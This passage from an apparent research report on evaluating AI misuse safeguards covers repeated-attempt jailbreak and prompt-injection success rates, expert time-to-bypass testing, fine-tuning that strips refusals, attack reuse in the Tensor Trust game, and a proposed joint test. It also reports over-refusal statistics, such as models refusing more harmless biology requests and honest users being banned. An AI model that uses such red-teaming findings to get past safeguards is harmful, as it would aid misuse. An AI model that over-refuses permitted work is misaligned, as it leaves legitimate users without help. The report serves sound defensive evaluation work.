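Measuring success at 1,000 attempts is expensive. For the 159 harmful requests that Feng and colleagues used, it takes 159,000 answers for each combination of attack and model. They wanted to predict the result from 100 attempts per request. Their method counts the successes for each request, finds the α and β that best explain the counts, and then extends the curve from the share already broken:

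predicted share broken at *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

For the Beta distribution in the table, the share broken after 100 attempts is 21.7%, so the predicted share after 1,000 is 1 − 0.783 × 0.1^0.1, or 37.8%. The exact figure is 37.3%.

Using each request's observed success rate as its true *p* in the simple formula gives wrong predictions for requests that failed all 100 times, because the formula then gives them no chance of ever succeeding. Feng and colleagues compared this simple method with the Beta method on three automated attacks, two models and two judges (programs that decide whether an answer is harmful). The simple method's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 12.04 percentage points on average and were nearly always too low. The Beta method's predictions were off by 1.66 points on average and by about 6 in the worst case. It was still fairly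 accurate with only 40 of the 159 requests, though its average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Three predictions for breaking 95% of requests were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are accurate enough to distinguish hundreds of attempts from thousands.

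These are good results, but the models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, are old and were easy to break. In every combination, the attacker succeeded on at least 72% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, so the experiment didn't cover the range that matters for testing a strong safeguard. The fitted α and β also apply only to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one judge, so a tester has to fit them again whenever any of these changes.

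A strong safeguard may also violate the Beta model's main assumption, that every request has some chance of success, however small. Under that assumption, an attacker with enough attempts will eventually succeed on every request. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports results up to 7,200 attempts per request. The attacker succeeded on 98.0% of requests to an ordinary Llama 2 model. On a version with extra safety training, the success rate was 40.7% after 1,200 attempts, 53.3% after 2,400 and 58.0% after 6,000, with no further increase by 7,200. The power law, fitted to the first two figures, would have predicted about 68% after 7,200 attempts. Some requests apparently had no realistic chance of success under that attack, so a forecast that assumed they all did would have overstated the risk.

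The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. The ranking of two safeguards could presumably reverse in the same way, so comparing them on single attempts may favour the wrong one.

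### What system cards report

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The clearest figures are for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. These rates don't apply to users asking for harmful help, which is a different problem, but they do show how repeated attempts affect a commercial system.

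The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. If every target had been equally vulnerable, the rates after ten and 100 attempts would have been 38% and 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks on an agent operating a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Added safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

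Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 allows a more direct check because it reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once in the same test. Gray Swan's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column below shows what the simple formula predicts from the share of successful attempts. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects what the agent reads before it acts.

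| System | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Expected if all were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |

Vulnerability was clearly uneven. A Beta distribution with the same average would give the 18 broken scenarios in the second row if α were about 0.19, which isn't far from the invented example above. (Fable 5.1's rows mostly describe its fallback model. Without probes, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, and no attack succeeded on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.)

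A stronger version of the attacker broke all 40 scenarios on Opus 5. Adding probes cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40. The probes would look very effective by the first measure alone and useless by the second. They did force the attacker to make more attempts for each success, which helps if each failed attempt is another chance to catch the person responsible.

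A success rate may not account for repeated attempts, even when it is reported alongside the number of attempts. In its report on Claude Opus 4.5's resistance to attacks in a web browser, Anthropic says the attacker had 100 attempts per environment and gives a success rate of 1.4% with the newest safeguards. This is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments that the attacker broke within 100 attempts, which could be far higher.

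The Fable 5.1 card gives less information about harmful requests. Anthropic sent the model 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and reported that the model refused 90.3% of the time. The model therefore didn't refuse about 59 of the 610 attempts, which could have come from as few as six of the requests or as many as 59. Anthropic must already know how many requests got through at least once and could publish that number without running another test. It would be useful for newer models too, since Anthropic reports that in agent tests Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared, while helping most often with legitimate security work.

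*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers report success at numbers of attempts chosen in advance. This is sensible, partly because a developer that chose the number afterwards could pick the one that made its result look best.

### Fifty requests, 100 times each

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. When they sent each request once, none of their three automated judges counted a success. They then collected 100 answers to each unchanged request at Ollama's default temperature.

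| Judge | Requests counted as broken within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model following written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

The first result means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent, then over 100 replies per request it would wrongly count as broken 63% of the requests that the model refused every time. Testers therefore need to check a sample of the requests that the judge counts as broken after all attempts, as well as its accuracy on single replies.

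The 42% figure is probably the most accurate, but it is rough. It relies on the researcher's personal judgement, and with 50 requests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 57%. The researcher largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the requests it had counted as successes. Even at the low end of the interval, a model that looked perfect on a single attempt gave harmful answers to a substantial share of the requests. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, a 0.54% chance of a harmful answer per attempt would produce the 42%.

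Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. Results from one small model from 2023 can't establish this for current commercial systems.

### One success or success every time

In all of these figures, a request counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose the opposite rule, under which an attack counts only if it succeeds on all *k* evaluations. For independent attempts, this measure is the average of *p*^*k* over the requests.

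Uneven vulnerability moves the two measures in opposite directions. If attempts succeed 1% of the time on average, two attempts at the same request both succeed 0.01% of the time if every request is equally vulnerable, and 0.1% of the time if vulnerability follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. Repeated success is more likely in the second case because a few requests are weak on every attempt.

When Monteuuis and colleagues asked the judge for ten verdicts and required all ten to be "harmful", measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. It didn't fall when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so the whole drop came from inconsistent verdicts. The test set had only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Requiring agreement is a good way to remove borderline verdicts, but it measures misuse resistance poorly. A model that gives out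 a dangerous recipe one time in ten would almost always pass a test that counted an attack only if it succeeded all ten times, even though the attacker would still have the recipe.

Success every time matters more to an attacker who can't recognize a wrong answer, or who needs many correct answers in a row. Even then, retries help. In Sharma and colleagues' 50-step illustration, an attacker with a 77% chance at each step had about two chances in a million of finishing. If the attacker can instead make *r* independent tries at each of *n* steps, and notices each failure before moving on, then

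chance of finishing = [1 − (1 − *p*)^*r*]^*n*

With two tries at each step, the chance rises to 6.6%, and with three, to 54%. These figures are probably too high because real retries aren't independent. A person who misunderstands a step may fail it the same way again.

### False blocks in long tasks

A legitimate user with a long task needs every step to succeed. AI agents now work through hundreds of steps, such as reading a file, running a program or searching the web, and a safeguard may check each one. If false blocks are independent, the formula for repeated attempts also gives the chance that a task is interrupted. At a false positive rate of 0.5% per step, 63% of 200-step tasks hit at least one false block, though the same safeguard would allow 99.5% of harmless requests on a benchmark of single questions. At 0.05% per step, 9.5% of tasks are still interrupted. To interrupt no more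 than one 200-step task in 20, the safeguard could wrongly block only about one step in 3,900.

The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it was for attacks, because false blocks cluster by subject. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, most of the fallbacks it recorded were on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Suppose that 5% of tasks involve a sensitive subject, and that the safeguard blocks 10% of the steps in those tasks and none in the rest. The average is still 0.5% per step, but only 5% of tasks are interrupted, instead of the 63% expected under independence. In those tasks, however, an uninterrupted run of 200 steps is practically impossible. A developer therefore can't work out the interruption rate from the average rate per step, and has to run whole tasks and count how many finish.

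### When an honest user tries again

An honest user can also try again after a block. How much this helps depends on whether chance or the content caused the block. If false blocks are purely random, one retry at each blocked step cuts the false-block rate per step from 0.5% to 0.0025%, and only about 0.5% of 200-step tasks are interrupted. Retrying sometimes works in practice, as the journalist whose question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback got a normal answer to it soon afterwards.

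When something in the request itself triggers the block, the user has to rephrase it, and an honest person may not know how. They would naturally explain why the request is legitimate, but in the student cyber defence competition, requests with such an explanation were refused more often than those without one.

Rephrasing also makes the false positive rate harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users each make one harmless request. A safeguard blocks 10 of them, and six of those 10 get an answer after rewording their request. The safeguard interrupted 1% of users but ultimately denied help to 0.4%. Both figures are useful, because the six who succeeded still lost time, and other users might have given up after the first refusal.

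Making a safeguard more lenient on retries also helps attackers, who reword failed requests too. A chemist on a fifth attempt can look much like someone probing for a weakness, and a company that bans accounts after repeated blocked requests may ban the chemist as well.

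## Expert testing and what changes after release

The UK's AI Security Institute measures effort by recording how long its experts take to find a universal bypass. Counting attempts is a poor measure of effort, because a program can send thousands of prompts while an expert is still planning one.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers tried to get both to help with biological misuse. They succeeded with the first in ten minutes, because a publicly known method worked on 98% of the requests. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new, more complex method, which worked on 89%. The institute estimates that the second model took about 40 times as much effort, and expects a novice would need far longer than its experts.

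It also found a universal bypass for every system it had tested. Bypassing the safeguards produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without them. Since determined experts could get past every developer's safeguards in the sample, the useful comparison is how much work each one took to bypass, which varied widely.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two developers, biological requests | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
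| One model, other requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model, which anyone can download, and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute attributes these gaps mainly to how much work companies put into their defences and which systems and subjects they choose to protect. Greater capability alone did little to improve resistance. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A good result for biology is therefore weak evidence about the same model's other safeguards, and no evidence about another company's.

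### How much one time can show

Davies (2025), who leads the team that measures time taken, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. If each of the two times came from one expert, whose chance of succeeding was the same in every hour of work, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio between the models would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. With ten experts per model and the same averages, it would run from 17 to about 100. The second model was probably harder to bypass, since known methods evidently failed on it, but the figure of 40 could easily be far off.

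The 40-fold gap may also not measure progress over time, because the institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), calls the change an improvement "between model generations". But two developers' recent models differed tenfold, so some of the gap could be a difference between companies.

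Testers also work under different conditions from attackers. For tests in 2025, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. This access should make a bypass quicker to find. OpenAI also switched off some enforcement, so the time testers took to find a bypass may leave out delays that bans would cause.

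Testers also get better over time. According to Davies, attackers have developed more sophisticated methods every time defenders have made progress. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break in 2026 may therefore be stronger than one that took seven hours in 2024. Automation makes these times even harder to interpret. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. An hour of an expert's time can now include a great deal of computing, and the number of hours doesn't show how much.

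### The 2026 results

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute's team got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A test the year before took seven hours, but the difference doesn't show that safeguards got worse. The earlier test covered biology, usually the best-defended subject, and on other subjects testers got past the safeguards of at least one model in the 2025 report in ten minutes.

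The evidence on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, appears to conflict. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card says that the institute found universal bypasses for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what a reliable bypass would cost an attacker in dollars. Its estimates varied more than a hundredfold across the four models tested, and it found no reliable bypass for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below about $14,000. Ten hours of an expert's time would cost only $5,000, even at $500 an hour. Both results could still be right, because OpenAI fixed the reported methods before release and the two groups may have had different access. A dollar estimate is useful because it puts labour and computing into the same unit, but it changes whenever either gets cheaper.

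OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private testing firms found no bypass that met its criteria. This is better evidence than a failure by outsiders, because the firms could see which part of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI's own searches found new bypass methods, which it then tried to block. The card also doesn't say how many hours the firms spent, so their result can't be compared with bypasses found in six or seven hours.

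The institute also reports its times without an over-refusal rate, so a model that refused every question about biology would look excellent. The institute notes that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend without hurting legitimate users, which could partly explain why biology requests took 30 times as long as others.

The Astra card includes one outside test that measured refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Youden's J rose from 0.65 to 0.78, so Astra was better at telling the two kinds of request apart, as well as more cautious. But biologists with harmless questions would meet nearly five times as many refusals, and measuring only time to bypass would not have shown that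 increase. OpenAI says that some of the better scores against bypasses for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### From testers' hours to real-world risk

Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but it is still a short time for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert testers' effort into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer and considers misuse by novices with less than $30,000.

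Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to some large-scale harm. Each tester then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records each tester's total after every hour. Banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the developer's identity checks.

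Account bans can delay an attacker for longer than it takes to find the bypass itself. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker then has a 9.6% chance of success per account and loses about 9.5 accounts on average before succeeding. If each replacement takes five hours to obtain, bans add about 47 hours. They add this delay only while the attacker is still searching, because a working bypass triggers no block and the account using it may look ordinary.

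The next step is a model of what attackers do with the delay. If people make *a* attempts a year at causing the harm, each success does damage *D*, *f*(*t*) describes how long they are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after time *t*, then

expected damage per year = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*)*f*(*t*) d*t*

If someone would have a given chance of success after 30 days with an unguarded model, they reach the same chance with a guarded model only after 30 days plus the time spent evading its safeguards. The developer calculates the expected damage with the guarded model, subtracts the damage expected if no AI were available, and compares the difference with a limit set in advance.

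Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and a model without safeguards gives anyone who works for 30 days a 10% chance of success. If 40% of attackers would work that long, 0.8 attempts a year succeed. Now suppose evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only 10% of attackers would work for the full 90. Successes fall to 0.2 a year. If 0.1 would have happened without AI, the model's contribution has fallen from 0.7 to 0.1. But if 30% of attackers would persist for 90 days, it falls only to 0.5. The result depends heavily on how soon attackers give up, which experts have to estimate because tests can't measure it.

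Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Its main advantage is that developers must state those inputs, so critics can dispute each one. It also shows when a response would come too late. In one simulation, risk passed the limit three months after a universal bypass suddenly became available, so a developer that could fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month would be in time.

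That works for harms that take months of preparation. The researchers leave faster harms, which probably include hacking, as an open problem. The Star reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would need.

### What wrongful bans cost

The formula includes the time attackers lose to bans but has no term for honest users who lose their accounts. A developer could therefore lower its estimated risk by banning people at the first doubtful request. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates would burden AI companies unnecessarily, but the burden on users deserves the same attention.

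Requiring several blocks before a ban protects most people, but not those whose ordinary work looks suspicious. Suppose a company bans anyone who gets ten blocks in a month, and two honest people each send 500 requests a month. The first has a false positive rate of 0.05% and practically no chance of a ban. The second is a security researcher with a rate of 2%, who can expect ten blocks a month and, beyond that inconvenience, has about a 54% chance of losing the service in the first month.

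A ban also harms the researcher far more than the blocks that caused it, because the researcher loses the 490 answers a month that the safeguard would have allowed. The false positive rate doesn't include these losses, since a banned user sends no requests. The rate may even fall as the company removes the people it blocks most often.

OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. Short of a ban, it can watch an account more closely, invite the user to apply for verified access, or have the model follow rules under which it refuses most dual-use requests on hacking. Companies that build products on its models can label each of their users so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

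These steps are sensible, and a wrongly flagged user would surely prefer stricter refusals to a closed account. But stricter refusals also block more requests, and if OpenAI counts those blocks as further evidence of misuse, an early mistake could lead to a ban. The card's description of enforcement omits the number of accounts OpenAI banned and the number of bans it reversed. An appeals process would provide a minimum count of wrongful bans, but it would miss users who moved to another service instead of appealing.

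### Weakening in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. This resembles wear in a bottle cap more closely than any other change that can follow a test, because use itself weakens the safeguard, even if the user isn't trying to get past it. Unlike a worn cap, the model recovers completely when the user starts a new conversation.

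Tests that send each request in a fresh conversation will miss safeguards that weaken as a conversation gets longer. If a model answers 1% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation and 10% after 200 messages, such a test will record a miss rate of 1%. Longer conversations can also help a safeguard, because a person's intent may become clear only over several messages.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra resists bypasses much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. Part of the evidence comes from automated attackers that converse with the model and adjust to its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. This is a demanding test of misuse resistance, but a longer conversation gives an attacker more tries and may also weaken the safeguard, and the test doesn't separate these effects. To isolate any weakening,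 a tester could send a harmful request once, after a long and harmless conversation, and compare the result with the same request sent at the start of a conversation. Repeating this with harmless requests would show whether over-refusal also changes.

### Retraining and updates

Some customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The AI Security Institute warns that this may create weaknesses that are hard to fix. With open-weight models, anyone can cheaply remove the refusal training and turn off separate monitors, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model learns less of it. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that this was effective for open biological models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

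A customer who retrains a model alters its safeguard, much as some people replace a child-resistant cap with an ordinary one. This differs from the safeguard wearing out or someone repeatedly trying to get past it. A test of the original model doesn't cover the altered copy, so a developer that sells fine-tuning needs to test models after customers have trained them.

An update changes the safeguard for everyone, and it may improve misuse resistance while worsening legitimate usability, or the reverse. An updated model therefore needs a new test of both, just as the CPSC recommends a new test when a manufacturer changes a package. OpenAI retests new models against bypasses from earlier testing and found no significant loss of resistance in Astra. Astra refused 97.3% of a set of adversarial prompts on high-risk biology, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. That gap is misleadingly large because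 OpenAI built the set from prompts designed to beat its earlier models. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a fairer sign of progress than the size of the gap.

Retesting only old attacks would also miss any increase in refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's own biology tests, run without the extra safeguards, the share of severe requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while refusals of harmless requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but earlier testers measured a different product. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on automated searches for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6, and said it would keep testing after release. Continuous testing makes sense when the safeguard keeps changing, and it should also track the false positive rate.

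### When a method spreads

A safeguard can also become less protective without changing, because somebody publishes a way past it. More people then make repeated attempts, and each starts from a better position. In the institute's comparison, testers beat the first model in minutes with a method that others had already found, but they had to invent one for the second. Once that new method is public, the second model might also be beaten in minutes.

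Suppose inventing a method takes seven hours and copying it takes ten minutes. A hundred attackers working separately would need 700 hours in total. If the first one shares the method, the total falls to 23.5 hours, an average of about 14 minutes each.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied whether people reuse attacks they have seen succeed. Their data came from Tensor Trust, an online game played in 2023 and 2024. Each player wrote instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and tried to get other players' models to grant them access. Players could read the full text of every attack on their own account and see whether it had worked. The researchers compared each attack a player received with similar ones circulating at the same time that never reached that player.

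| Attack | Used by the player against others within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and succeeded | 10.0% |
| Received, and failed | 0.72% |
| Circulating, but not received | 0.03% |

Players mostly copied what worked, and did so quickly. Of the successful attacks they reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within a day. Texts that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful break-ins. These texts succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to use.

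Seeing an attack work led hardly any players to start attacking. Reuse came mostly from players who were already attacking others, and only six of 3,244 attackers made their first attack with a text they had received. If the same is true elsewhere, publishing a bypass mainly makes existing attackers more effective. How far the result applies outside the game is uncertain, because the game rewarded attacks, the models were much weaker than today's, and nobody risked a ban or prosecution. People who want to cause real harm may also search for methods, whereas the players received them without searching.

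The child test measures a similar effect when an adult gives a demonstration for children to copy. Copying text is easier than copying a hand movement, so the effect is probably larger for AI safeguards. In the game, 64% of reused attacks were exact copies of the original. The institute's times would be more informative if it also recorded how long a second person takes to use a method after being shown it.

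Defenders also learn from successful attacks. Among players who returned to the game within a week of a break-in, 78% changed their defences, and the success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. But the owner returned after only 27% of break-ins. An AI company has a considerable advantage because it can repair its model for all users at once, provided it hears about the method. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security reports could describe an attack without including its full text, so that defenders can fix the weakness without every reader receiving a working copy.

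## A joint test for an AI safeguard, worked through

A company could follow official guidance on AI safeguards closely and still not learn how many legitimate users its safeguards block. A joint test would measure both kinds of failure, blocked legitimate users and successful misuse, on the same version of a system, as the packaging test does for a bottle. The test in this section is hypothetical, and its pass marks and results are invented.

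### What official guidance covers

The American guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recommends that developers have skilled people attack their safeguards, with at least as much information as a real attacker would have. If the testers have less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by making their task easier. The developer should also record who the testers were, how long they had and what access they got.

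NIST's draft acknowledges that safeguards can block legitimate users but doesn't recommend measuring the problem. It says developers may be unable to stop all misuse of AI for hacking without also blocking some harmless work. For biology and chemistry, it lists the risk of restricting useful science too much as a challenge. It also advises developers to consider the benefits and drawbacks of their safeguards, which is hard to do without knowing how often those safeguards block legitimate users.

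The UK's AI Security Institute sets out five steps in the summary of its principles for evaluating safeguards. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Legitimate users don't appear in the summary, but a developer could easily add them in the first step by requiring that safeguards stop no more than one virologist in ten, and then gather evidence for that as well.

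The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI states the aim most directly. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is an optional way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The opening principles of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourage developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that such precise methods take more effort than blunt ones. But this principle doesn't specify how much reduction is "undue", so a developer can't pass or fail it. The code's commitment on safety measures, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), is meant to keep large-scale risks acceptable.

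### Freezing the system

Suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot that uses a classifier to detect dangerous biology. Before the test, the developer freezes the model, the classifier, its threshold, the chatbot's standing instructions, the fallback model and the rules for banning accounts. Otherwise, the developer could run the harmless requests on a lenient version and the attacks on a strict one, then publish two good results even though no single version had achieved both. Ulurmak and Kurban also call for evaluations locked to one version.

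An outside organization runs the test, announces it in advance and publishes the result. This stops the developer from quietly repeating the test until a weak system passes by luck.

### Two panels of legitimate users

The general panel consists of 20,000 real requests, each from a different person who has agreed to take part, so that a few heavy users cannot determine the result. The requests come from ordinary use because thresholds that work on carefully written prompts can block far more of the requests people actually make. They must also be different from the requests that the developer used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the same separation in their experiments.

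Biologists review only the requests that the system blocks or sends to a weaker model, and count the harmless ones as false blocks. Misuse is so rare in ordinary traffic that they can assume nearly all the other requests are harmless. They therefore read perhaps a few dozen requests instead of 20,000.

The specialist panel has 300 people who work with pathogens, toxins or protein design, including some at hospitals, small companies and institutions outside the United States. Each specialist chooses one task from their recent work before seeing the system. The test uses whole tasks because one false block can ruin a long piece of work. The specialists use whatever access they already have, so someone who has never applied for verified access does the task without it.

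The organizers also need to decide which tasks a legitimate specialist should be able to complete. NIST sorts biological and chemical tasks into three groups that could help:

| Group | Examples | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing literature, planning experiments | 150 specialist tasks |
| High-impact dual-use | Solving laboratory problems, producing biological agents for research | 150 specialist tasks |
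| Predominantly harmful | Spreading an agent, evading checks on DNA orders | Questions for the attackers |

Sorting the tasks this way lets the organizers publish a separate result for each group, so readers can see whether the safeguard blocks literature reviews or only the most sensitive laboratory work. People will still disagree about individual cases, especially in the middle group.

### How many harmless requests are enough

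If a safeguard blocks a share *f* of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks none of *n* independent requests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *f*, the tester needs enough requests to bring that chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

Showing that the false-block rate is under 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless requests with no false blocks, and showing that it is under 0.05% takes about 6,000. A benchmark of 250 safe questions, such as XSTest, can at best show that the rate is under about 1.2%.

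A test that allows no false blocks would fail many good systems. A safeguard with a true false-block rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would handle 3,000 requests without a false block only 22% of the time. A test with a larger sample can allow a few false blocks and give the same confidence. The table rounds the numbers up to the nearest hundred.

| False blocks allowed | Requests needed to show a rate under 0.1% | Requests needed to show a rate under 0.05% |
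|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 9,500 |
| 5 | 10,600 | 21,100 |
| 12 | 19,500 | 38,900 |

With 20,000 requests and a limit of 12 false blocks, a safeguard whose true rate of false blocks is 0.05% passes 79% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.1% passes only 4% of the time. The extra requests add little work for people because a computer can send them and people read only the blocked ones.

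The same precision isn't practical for specialists, because each one has to give up working time. With a panel of 300 specialists, the system passes if false blocks stop no more than 21 of them (7%) from finishing their tasks, which gives 95% confidence that the true share is below 10%. A system that stops 5% of specialists would pass about 95% of the time.

### Attackers with and without a known method

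Sixty people with experience bypassing safeguards attack the system. Each has 20 hours and 5,000 requests, and may use automated tools. If the developer would normally ban a tester, the organizers let the tester keep the account but deduct the hours it would take to get a new one. They adapted this rule from Clymer and colleagues' method.

The testers try to get the guarded model to answer ten questions from the predominantly harmful group. A tester succeeds by getting at least five answers that biologists judge at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The organizers pay testers who succeed, because NIST recommends giving testers an incentive to complete the task.

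The organizers then show another 60 people the methods that came closest to working for the original testers, along with known bypasses of earlier versions, and give each person five hours to attack the same system. This step corresponds to the demonstration in the child test and is meant to estimate what would happen if a method spread. The organizers use new people because the original testers have already had 20 hours of practice.

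Together, the two groups spend at most 1,500 hours, less than half the time that people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers. A large developer could clearly manage this, though a small one might struggle.

### Repeating the test in long conversations

The organizers also send 500 harmful requests, each once at the start of a new conversation and once after 200 harmless messages. None of the requests uses a bypass, so any difference between the two results should come mainly from the length of the conversation. They then send the general panel's 20,000 requests after 200 harmless messages, in case the safeguard becomes stricter in long conversations.

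Adding a request to the end of someone else's conversation is somewhat artificial, because real users usually stay on related subjects. Using conversations about biology for some of the requests would help. The test would still miss attackers who reveal their aims gradually, but the 60 experienced testers can try this approach.

### The pass marks

A system has to meet all six marks.

| Part of the test | Pass mark | What a pass shows with 95% confidence |
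|---|---|---|
| General panel | No more than 12 false blocks in 20,000 requests | False positive rate under 0.1% |
| Specialist panel | No more than 21 of 300 people stopped | Fewer than 10% of such specialists stopped |
| Attackers without a known method | None of 60 succeeds | Fewer than 5% of such attackers succeed |
| Attackers shown known methods | No more than 2 of 60 succeed | Fewer than about 10% of such attackers succeed |
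| Harmful requests in long conversations | No more than 1 of 500 answered | Miss rate under 1% for undisguised requests |
| Harmless requests in long conversations | No more than 12 false blocks in 20,000 requests | False positive rate under 0.1% |

The confidence applies to people and requests like those in the test. The sixty hired experts weren't randomly sampled from real attackers, some of whom will be more skilled or more patient.

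Borderline systems will often fail the test. If one in 100 such experts could beat a safeguard, at least one of the 60 would beat it in 45% of tests. If results were independent, a system with a 95% chance of meeting each of the six marks would meet them all only about 74% of the time. Developers therefore have to aim well above the minimum, as package manufacturers do.

### Four designs

Suppose that the developer tests four versions of its biology classifier, named here after how they behave.

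| Result | Balanced | Lenient | Strict | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks, general panel (limit 12) | 7 | 3 | **64** | 8 |
| Specialists stopped (limit 21) | 16 | 6 | **41** | **118** |
| Attackers succeeding without a known method (limit 0) | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers succeeding with known methods (limit 2) | 1 | **19** | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful requests answered in long conversations (limit 1) | 1 | **9** | 0 | 0 |
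| False blocks in long conversations (limit 12) | 9 | 4 | **70** | 10 |
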